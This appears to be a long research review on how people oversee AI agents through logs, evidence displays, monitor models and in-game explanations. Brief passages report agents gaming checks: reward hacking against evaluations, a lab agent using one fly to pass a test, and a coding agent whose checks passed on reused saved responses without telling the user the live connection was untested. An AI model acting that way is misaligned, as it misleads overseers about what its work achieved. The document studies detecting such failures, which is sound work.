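Watching an agent more closely may not solve this problem. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct visible problematic actions to the same extent.

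Interviews and other qualitative evidence from that study suggest that people intervened when they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having a way to stop the agent was not enough. The developers' habit of agreeing a plan beforehand may therefore prevent some mistakes, even though the plan is a poor guide to what the agent later did.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

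Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents makes people worse at oversight, partly because of how agents are currently designed. That would make better habits harder to maintain.

The researchers argue that users have to divide their attention among pursuing a goal, following a long stream of plans, reasoning and actions, and approving some of them. Most requests for approval are routine, so after a while users approve them without looking closely, which the researchers call approval fatigue.

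When an agent does the work, the user has less of the practice and familiarity with the details needed to spot an unusual mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases when it fails.

Training could make matters worse. Suppose tired users tend to approve plans with short, confident explanations. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it will produce more explanations of that kind, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop could occur but don't report observing it.

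Their position paper relies on research into older forms of automation, studies of AI use and users' own reports. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some support for its argument about attention. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the supplied tests had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Participants seem to have become less vigilant after a single success, but only six people experienced the longer gap.

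In the same experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse at oversight. But participants' experience with agents was not clearly linked to the number of defects they fixed. With only 36 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Some had learned to expect traps, which people may not do in ordinary work. Still, the improvement suggests that practice at oversight can help when people find out what they missed. To test for a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for months.

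Mitchell and colleagues agree that better logs are part of the solution, but argue that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that heavy use of agents weakens both. Improving a log's layout won't make a tired reviewer alert. An explanation can also anchor readers to the agent's view before they have formed their own.

The paper therefore recommends measures that do not depend on the log, such as breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. It does not test how well these measures work together for people who oversee agents.

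### When logs are most useful

The case for logs is much stronger when the reader is a specialist with time to investigate. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

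The agent's final figures were close enough to the correct values to pass the laboratory's test. When the team reviewed how the agent had produced them, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

Suppose three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on, so the average is 5. An agent that measures only the second fly also reports 5, but it would have reported 2 or 8 if it had picked one of the others. A reader can find this mistake from a record of the calculation, but not by checking the number alone.

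These reviewers knew the correct method, had designed the task and could examine the run afterwards. Most users are in a weaker position. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, which may be longer than answering the question without the agents would take.

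Specialists can miss mistakes too. A researcher in the same laboratory described a fault that shifts every label in a video analysis by one frame. It can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer has to know to look for the fault.

Logs are also more useful after a known failure, because the reader no longer has to decide whether anything went wrong. If the aquarium family found that their tickets cost more than the agent had calculated, they could check the log to see where each price came from. A reasonable plan would be less likely to reassure them, since they would already know the total was wrong.

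According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators can work out which models or parts of the harness, such as its filters, contributed to an incident if developers keep the inputs and outputs of each one. Investigators also need the complete input to the model, since a summary may leave out the text that led to the failure.

Evaluators can also use logs to detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need the agent's instructions and constraints as well as its actions to identify such cases. It also notes that reasoning text can reveal an intention before any action does. Fable 5's reasoning about its repeated training runs also revealed its intention.

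An agent's own explanation may be incomplete or wrong, so investigators also need the execution log. Even if nobody reads a log until something goes wrong, it supports accountability because it can help an outsider establish what the agent did, what permissions it had and who approved its actions. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt an agent, so they do not have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. Because logs can contain personal information, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted versions in incident reports and sharing fuller ones with investigators when necessary.

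An organisation could also use a log to blame whoever clicked "approve", even if that person could not realistically have understood the action. Passi and Singh therefore argue that anyone overseeing an agent needs time, training and relevant expertise, and that organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to stop the agent.

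## Which log designs help the reader, and at what price?

Few people have time to read an agent's full list of steps, so researchers have designed shorter or better organised replacements. Some designs help people check whether an answer is correct, and one saved time in a small trial. Others reveal choices the agent made on the user's behalf, but take the reader more time or effort.

### Cards for choices the user never specified

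A short request leaves many decisions to the agent. Someone who asks for a web app to organise a potluck dinner probably won't say how to calculate the number of dishes, so the agent picks a formula. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a tool from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto that points out such choices while the agent is still working.

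The researchers first interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched an agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. Most found the agent's running account hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven picked up their phone or opened social media. They wanted help they could easily ignore.

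Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a panel beside the agent's chat:

1. When the user sends a request, the extension detects from the browser's network traffic that a wait has begun.
2. It collects the conversation, the agent's reasoning text, the code so far and any images.
3. A small, fast language model turns this material into two kinds of card. Decision cards name choices that the request did not specify, such as the formula for dishes. Explore cards suggest new directions, such as tracking guests' allergies.
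4. The user can open a card to see the code or reasoning behind it, ask questions about it or draft the next instruction. The panel cannot change the agent's work.

In the trial, 16 employees of a large technology company each completed one task with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

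| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

The decision cards are meant to help people notice choices they had not asked for. Scores for noticing such choices and for feeling that they understood what the agent was doing both rose, but neither increase was statistically significant. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a real improvement, and six participants described discovering an unwanted choice during a run. One of them saw what kind of game the agent was building, wanted something else and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person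 understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better, and people's ratings of their own performance did not change significantly.

Mental demand on participants doubled. They welcomed some of this effort because they were thinking about their own project, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's work. Suggestions that were too far ahead were tiring. One person described a loop in which a new suggestion appeared while they were still following up the last one. A card can also be accurate but concern a decision the reader doesn't want to make. For example, a designer with no coding background received a card about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font.

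Many participants also said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. A summary meant to support oversight can draw people away from the work they are overseeing. The trial tested the cards and the chat together, so it does not show which kept people on the task. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

### Showing the results the agent did not report

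A reader who notices a choice may still not know whether it mattered. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose showing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent returns a price, and the teacher confirms that it matches the website. But the agent wrongly assumed that every child lives in the state, so the school owes a surcharge on arrival.

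The price was correct for the question the teacher asked but wrong for this group of children. Checking it against the source could not reveal the problem, but a second price for visitors from outside the state would have.

A path map is a grid. Each column is one complete way of doing the task, with its result at the top, and the rows list the available choices. The filled boxes in a column show which choices led to that result.

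The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested the idea on data analysis, where defensible choices about the statistical model or the factors to control for can lead to very different results. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive.

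For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which always had the lowest or highest result of the nine. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just three: the lowest, the median and the highest. They gave their best estimate of the true relationship before and after. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (advice − first belief)

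A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose someone first estimates that having children raises the rate of affairs by 2 points, then sees an analysis with an estimate of 10 and revises theirs to 8. The weight of advice is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. When participants saw several results, the researchers counted the result each participant had moved towards as the advice.

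| Outcome | Several analyses compared with one | Interval | Nine analyses compared with three | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.10 |
| Distance from the median result, in standardised units | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 | −0.45 | −1.66 to 0.77 |
| Width of the person's range of plausible values, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | −0.02 to 0.05 | +0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
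| Review time, in seconds | +138 | 103 to 173 | +26 | −64 to 115 |
| Difficulty of the material, rated from 1 to 9 | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 | +0.35 | −0.56 to 1.24 |

Seeing several analyses reduced the weight of advice by 0.28, an effect size of −0.63. In the example, this would lower the weight from 0.75 to 0.47 and the person's final estimate from 8 to about 5.8. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this a reduction in overreliance, but they use the word in an unusual sense, because no analysis was wrong. People over-relied if they let one extreme result pull their estimate too far.

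The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always extreme. An agent's only result will sometimes lie near the middle, where there is less to correct. The researchers also excluded some values far outside the range from 0 to 1, which they had not planned to do.

The researchers expected people who saw conflicting results to become less certain, but the range of values participants considered plausible hardly widened. Several said they had allowed for more uncertainty, while others settled on the median or looked for the one correct analysis. The map shows, in part, that the answer depends on choices the data cannot settle, and people who move to the middle without becoming less certain have missed this.

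The comparison between nine analyses and three is inconclusive, because every interval includes zero and only 24 people saw each version. The researchers suggest that a small sample may be a good compromise. That is sensible because producing more analyses takes more resources, but the experiment does not show that three work as well as nine.

In this study, readers seldom came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the model or to the factors it included. If a log lists only what the agent did, readers have to work out for themselves what else it could have done.

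Path maps also need more computation. A task with three yes-or-no choices has eight possible paths, and one with ten has 1,024, so the agent has to choose which to run and might leave out the one the user needs. The experiment used paths that human experts had already designed, so it did not test whether an agent can find sensible alternatives or measure how much computation running them takes.

### Linking an answer to the pages behind it

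Often a reader just wants to know whether the answer is correct. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined how much of a web agent's record helps with that. Across 96 recorded tasks, agents averaged about 12 steps, but only a quarter of the steps helped to trace or check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed searches.

HANSEL is a program that shows the reader which web pages support an agent's answer. It divides the execution log into the pages the agent visited, then gives a language model the user's question, the agent's answer and the record for each page. The model selects the supporting pages and the passages to highlight. HANSEL then opens each selected page live and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, so that the reader sees the page roughly as the agent left it.

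Suppose a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent mistakenly searches the neighbouring city of Highland Park. HANSEL shows the results page with the location highlighted in red. The user can change it to Detroit there without losing the student filter or the sorting by price. Checking the result this way takes less effort than repeating the task, which is when Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help.

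The researchers tested how well HANSEL selected evidence separately from how the evidence affected people. On the 96 recorded tasks, HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it selected were among those the annotators had marked. About 16% of the highlighted passages were irrelevant or did not appear on the page.

In the test on people, 14 participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had up to five minutes to submit a correct one. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full list of steps.

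| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a correct submission | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Effort, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were faster with HANSEL and found the work easier. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but a difference of four answers could easily be chance. The rise in confidence was much clearer. Confidence also rose with the interface that listed requirements and assumptions for a web agent, where people became more confident in wrong answers but did not find more of them. Zhang and colleagues report confidence for right and wrong answers together, so their figures do not show whether the extra confidence was justified. Some participants used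 the pages to check the answer themselves, while others only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions.

HANSEL is brief partly because it leaves out plans that the agent abandoned and pages that it could not open. If an agent couldn't open the cheapest shop's website, for example, the reader needs to know that before accepting "the lowest price". HANSEL does reveal when an agent consulted nothing, because there are then no evidence pages to show. This happened when one agent relied on its own knowledge to name a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum.

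### Letting a model choose what the user should check

A long programming job can produce far more material than a web search, and the important decision may be a single line in one of many files. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a monitor that reads the record and flags decisions for the user to verify.

To help the monitor navigate the record, ordinary software first splits it into small pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and a source location, and groups the pieces into behaviours. In a record of an agent's session, a behaviour consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied. In program code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software then links related behaviours into a graph. No language model helps build the graph, so it contains no invented evidence, although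 the monitor can still misread it.

The researchers compared monitors with and without the graph on three sets of 100 examples:

- In one set, they deleted requirements from a program's specification, and the monitor had to find behaviour that the specification no longer covered.
- In another, they changed five documented behaviours in each program without causing any existing test to fail. For example, a program might count similar answers as correct instead of requiring an exact match.
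- The last set came from real coding sessions. The researchers cut each record off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

The graph helped most models on most measures. On the altered programs, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the relevant code from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but the model's score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

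On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of cases without the graph and 61% with it, and no model did better. A user who relied on the monitor alone would therefore often miss the evidence for a decision that mattered. This could happen more often in practice than in the test, because the test includes only decisions that users noticed and objected to. Models also did worse on longer sessions. Across three models working without the graph, the average share of cases with at least one correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest.

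These tests all evaluate models, and they do not show that people make better decisions with a monitor's help. Sun and colleagues also describe five cases in which they added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because the agent reused saved responses. Without the graph, Codex had not told the user that the live connection was untested, but it did so when it had the graph. These cases were based on known problems, and they show that such a warning is possible, but not how often it would appear or how many needless warnings would come with it.

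### The fields of a useful log

These designs and the mistakes that people missed in earlier experiments suggest five things a log should record. The table applies them to the aquarium task from the Magentic-UI trials, in which a family compared annual passes with daily tickets. The entries are illustrative.

| Field | Example entry | What a reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "I used the average of the daily prices." | A choice that the user did not make |
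| Alternatives | "At weekend prices, the tickets would cost more." | A choice that could change the answer |
| Assumptions | "The family lives outside Washington State." | A conflict with something only the user knows |
| Evidence | "Adult price: ticket page, with the date selected." | A figure that the source does not support |
| Sought but not found | "I found no youth price, so I estimated it." | A guess or an incomplete search |

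None of the experiments tested these fields one at a time, so the evidence for each is indirect. The case for the last field is still strong, because participants in the Magentic-UI trials often overlooked a guessed price or an incomplete search.

None of the five fields records why the agent acted as it did, which is an advantage because stated reasons are hard to verify. A reader can check the evidence and the failed searches against the execution log, and can test an alternative by running it. An alternative is informative even if the agent never considered it. Someone investigating the cause of a failure would still want the reasoning text.

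The log also has to be selective. A coding session can involve dozens of actions, and five entries for each would be longer than the list they replaced. Only decisions that could change the result or would be hard to undo need all five. But whatever selects those decisions will miss some, as HANSEL and the monitors did, so each entry should link to the complete execution log.

When several people and agents share the work, a log may need to cover the people too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or failed oversight.

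European law will require logs but not readable reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically so that people can trace how the systems functioned. *Article 14* adds that the people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A readable log could help with this, but neither article requires the system to state its reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, so neither applies yet as of December 2026. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The act does give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions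 that significantly affect them. According to RGPD's *Article 86*, the organisation using the AI must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

### Should the agent ask first?

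An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking the user before it starts. A question takes seconds to answer and saves the agent from working in the wrong direction. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the plan named two measures of success, accuracy and recall, without saying which mattered more. With the graph, Codex asked which to prioritise, and the user chose accuracy. Showing both results afterwards would have meant doing the optimisation twice.

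Ten questions also take far less work than 1,024 paths, but the user has to be there to answer them. Pu and colleagues' participants often left while an agent worked, and six described the strain of returning to check whether it had stalled or needed input. Each question also interrupts the user, and many trivial ones could cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The agent also can't ask some questions at the start. It may find that residency affects the price only when it opens the ticket page. Users may be unable to state a preference until they see the options side by side. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see the clearest benefit from displaying alternatives in high-stakes tasks that depend on the user's circumstances and involve many criteria.

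No experiment here compared asking the user beforehand with showing alternatives afterwards. The choice probably depends on when the agent discovers the issue and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Asking makes more sense if the answer affects everything that follows, or if the next action is hard to reverse. Showing alternatives makes more sense if the agent can produce them with little effort and the user can still change course. For the school trip, the agent could look up the prices for residents and non-residents without interrupting anyone, then ask which children live in the state before it buys the tickets.

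## Do explanations improve human-AI teams that act in real time?

In experiments on live teamwork, natural-language explanations have helped some people and slowed others. The clearest gains came from a display that showed the agent's next few moves without giving reasons. People working alongside an agent have to act while they read, unlike people reviewing its finished work. In the version of *Overcooked* used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), soup cooks in four seconds, so a message that takes two seconds to read uses up half that time, and the kitchen may have changed before the person finishes reading.

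### What a teammate needs to know

Researchers often say that a teammate needs situation awareness. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that it has three levels: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, Blue perceives that Green is carrying a plate, understands that Green is getting ready to serve soup and predicts that Green will walk to the pot. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) applies the same levels to an agent's messages, which can report its current state, its goals and reasoning, or its planned actions.

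Teammates have a shared mental model when they understand the task, their roles and the likely problems in compatible ways. They build it through training, briefings and experience working together. If Blue has learned that Green always handles the plates, Green doesn't have to announce each trip to fetch one.

Situation awareness suggests that a message will help if it gives people information they could not see or work out, especially what the agent will do next. Shared mental models, by contrast, suggest that messages will help most at the start, and less once teammates can anticipate each other. Both benefits depend on the agent behaving consistently. Lou and colleagues warn that a person's understanding of an agent can go out of date when the agent revises its plans during a task.

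### Faster novices and slower experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured both awareness and performance in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and an AI helper had to build a house from 89 objects. The helper could gather materials, craft some items and leave them in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person could always see the game from the helper's point of view.

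The researchers wrote the helper's policy as small decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and another used that inference to choose the helper's action. People saw one of three displays: no explanation, a status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the decision trees with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the software interrupted the game to show them multiple-choice questions. The table compares their answers with those they gave without an explanation.

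| Level of awareness | Status message | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the situation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Understanding the helper's decisions | Better | Better, and also better than with status messages |
| Predicting the helper's actions | No clear change | Better |

In the second experiment, 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house with the helper, once with each display. They had first built it alone, and their solo times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

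Novices finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation or with the decision tree, which gave them no clear benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them.

So the only display that improved people's predictions in the first experiment did not make either group faster in the second. One likely reason is that people in the first experiment only had to watch, while those in the second had to build a house as they read. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate the helper, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. Experts were also slower when the display included the helper's inference about what they were doing as well as its choice of action. However, scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays, so the evidence that the displays overloaded people is indirect.

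Despite these drawbacks, both novices and experts tended to rate the helper with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation.

The contrast between novices and experts needs replication, because the groups were small and the researchers divided the players only after seeing their building times. The person and the helper also had different jobs, so they had less to negotiate than two cooks who can each do every task.

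### Turning an agent's choices into messages

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in *Overcooked*. It used a type of agent introduced in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which explains that players have to coordinate at two levels. Players must divide up the subtasks, so that they don't both fetch a plate for the same soup, and avoid bumping into each other.

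The agent has a neural network for each level. A "manager" chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a "worker" chooses the moves to carry it out. A person can't read the manager's weights, but each subtask has a name that software can put into a sentence. The message therefore reports the choice that guides the agent's moves, without a second system to infer it. It doesn't explain why the manager made that choice.

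In a pilot with eight graduate students, the software generated a message at every time step. The manager also chose a subtask at every step and often switched subtasks even when the agent's work was stable. Players could not understand the messages in time to respond, and many of the switches had no value for coordination. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited the messages to four situations. The examples below fill in their message templates.

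| Situation | Example message |
|---|---|
| The person is in the agent's way | "Excuse me, I want to serve soup." |
| The agent starts an essential step, such as adding the last onion | "I'll place an onion in the pot." |
| The agent has travelled a set distance since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish." |
| The manager switches to a new subtask | "Now I'll pick up an onion." |

The software waited at least six seconds between messages. In the main experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second games set in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. Fourteen received no messages, 14 saw each message as text at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, and ten heard the same words in a synthetic voice.

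| Measure | No messages | Text | Audio | Text and audio combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 | 114.2 |
| Improvement per game, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| Bond with the agent, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 | Not reported |

Players with messages scored about 11 points (roughly half a soup) lower than players without them, but improved faster. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = .136, *d* = −0.51 for score; *p* = .087, *d* = 0.59 for improvement).

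Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But players with messages may have been catching up after a worse start. If the scores are four-game averages and rose steadily, players with messages went from about 100 points in the first game to about 128 in the last, while players without messages went from about 118 to about 132. Four games are too few to show whether players with messages would eventually have scored higher.

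The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large effect reliably. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Their sum is 2.80, and multiplying it by 0.336, the factor for groups of 14 and 24, gives 0.94. Fernandes and Sardinha's figure of 0.86 fits a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction.

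A non-significant result from groups this small cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Rough 95% intervals calculated from the published figures run from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4 for the average score, and from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 10 for improvement per game. Messages could have moderately lowered these players' average score while helping them learn, but they are unlikely to have raised it by much. Most of the players were experienced with video games, rating their familiarity at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so novices might respond differently.

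### When the agent doesn't do what it announced

The weaker bond with the speaking agent was the experiment's most robust result (*p* = .003). It remained significant after Fernandes and Sardinha corrected for testing 13 ratings. Players who received text messages reported about as strong a bond as players who received no messages.

The researchers argue that speech makes an agent seem like a partner making commitments. The manager can switch subtasks at the next time step, so "I'll pick up an onion" may correctly describe its current choice but poorly predict what the agent does. One player who read the text noticed that, in the last two games, the agent repeatedly announced one action and then did another. The manager could switch subtasks in all three groups, but only players who received messages could see the agent contradict an announcement, and this was harder to miss when the agent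 spoke. Several players with text messages did not notice the messages until later games.

Other explanations are possible. Only ten people heard the audio, and the voice depended on their browser and operating system, so some may have disliked the voice itself. But the mismatch is a problem in any format. Knowing which subtask the agent had chosen at a given moment would help a supervisor looking for the cause of a mistake, but a teammate needs to know whether the agent will still be doing that subtask two seconds later.

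Players also wanted messages that would help them divide the work. One said the agent announced its next action but could only guess what the player wanted, and the player could not tell it to act differently. Another wanted the agent to notice mistakes and say "Get out the way" instead of describing its own plan.

### Showing the next three moves

Wang and colleagues displayed predictions of the agent's moves as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. They trained a separate model on records of the agent playing with other AI partners. During the game, this model used the last ten time steps to predict the agent's next three actions. The method treated the agent as a black box and did not change its behaviour.

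The researchers divided 87 people into three groups. One saw the model's predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Everyone played in five kitchens with two types of agent, one trained with a wider range of partners than the other. The game ran at five steps per second, so the arrows showed only the next three steps, or 0.6 seconds.

The model's predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens. They did not help in the fifth, where the obvious plan was for one cook to fill the pots while the other served. The cooks' routes hardly crossed, so players had little to gain from knowing the agent's next step.

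Random predictions brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from the arrows alone. The model's predictions were right for 60% to 87% of actions, depending on the agent and kitchen, which shows that a display can help even when some of its predictions are wrong. People who saw the model's predictions also felt better able to predict their partner.

The arrows were most useful when the agent had two reasonable routes. In one example, it could reach the serving area from above or below, and the two types of agent chose different routes from similar positions. A player who saw the arrows could stay out of the way without knowing why the agent preferred its route.

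### Teammates that talk during play

Language models let agents write their own messages instead of filling in templates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 68 people who made burgers with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The agent acted on simple rules because waiting for the language model before every action would have been too slow. The model adjusted the agent's priorities and wrote messages of fewer than ten words.

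Each person played in one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. Everyone played three games with an agent that inferred their habits from earlier play and three with an agent that did not. The table shows the average of each person's best score with each agent.

| Who could send messages | Agent that did not infer habits | Agent that inferred habits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
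| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Scores were highest without messages and lowest when both sides could send them, and the overall effect of communication was significant. The comparison closest to a test of decision logs is between no messages and messages only from the agent, where scores differed by 9 to 11 points. With 17 or 18 people per group, that difference could be chance.

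Most people who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead. Some found the messages useful because they could avoid a job the agent had said it was doing. Others, like the *Overcooked* players, noticed that the agent's words did not match its actions. People felt better understood by the agent that inferred their habits, but they did not score significantly higher with it.

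*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a small experiment, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Human-AI teams talked less than all-human teams, especially on harder tasks, and the researchers suggest that this may have lowered their performance. However, they did not set how much each team talked, so people may have talked less because working with the AI was already going badly.

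Several newer systems let players speak to an AI teammate. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a shooting-game companion that follows spoken orders such as "clear the second floor" and replies aloud. In *Talking-to-Build*, Li, Wang and Poesio (2025) found that 30 people performed better in Minecraft when they could give a language model instructions in ordinary words instead of typing commands. These systems help a person direct an agent, which is a different benefit from helping the person understand what the agent is about to do.

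The largest trial so far had no comparison that could isolate the effect of an AI teammate's messages. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the game company KRAFTON ran a public test of PUBG Ally, a talking teammate for its shooting game PUBG, in June and July 2026. A language model steers a faster control system that carries out the teammate's actions. Among surveyed players, the share who would recommend the teammate exceeded the share who would not by 25.1 percentage points. This shows that many players liked it but doesn't measure whether its messages helped them play. *LeagueBot* (2026), which introduces a voice companion for beginners in the competitive game League of Legends, notes that little research has tested voice assistants in fast games.

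People also have trouble deciding during play when to rely on an AI teammate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could mute an AI teammate before a question to stop it from answering for the rest of the round. Teams muted it more on topics where AI was weak, such as music, but they rarely chose the best moment. By the time they recognised a problem, the AI might already have lost them points. Warning teams before a question that the AI is weak on the topic might help, but the experiment did not test this.

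### Operators of uncrewed vehicles

Explanations have a better record with people who manage vehicles than with people who share a kitchen with an agent. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean the information an agent gives about its plans, reasoning and expected results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues studied people managing several uncrewed vehicles with an AI assistant. Greater transparency improved their performance without drawbacks such as longer response times.

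*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of displays based on the three levels of situation awareness. Transparency helped operators perform better and judge when to trust the agent, without necessarily increasing their workload. Trust rose with transparency, but did not rise further when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. That may be a good result, since an uncertain agent should not always gain more trust.

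The evidence covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found only 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, studied systems that steer ships away from collisions. Transparency in these systems affected awareness and performance but not mental workload.

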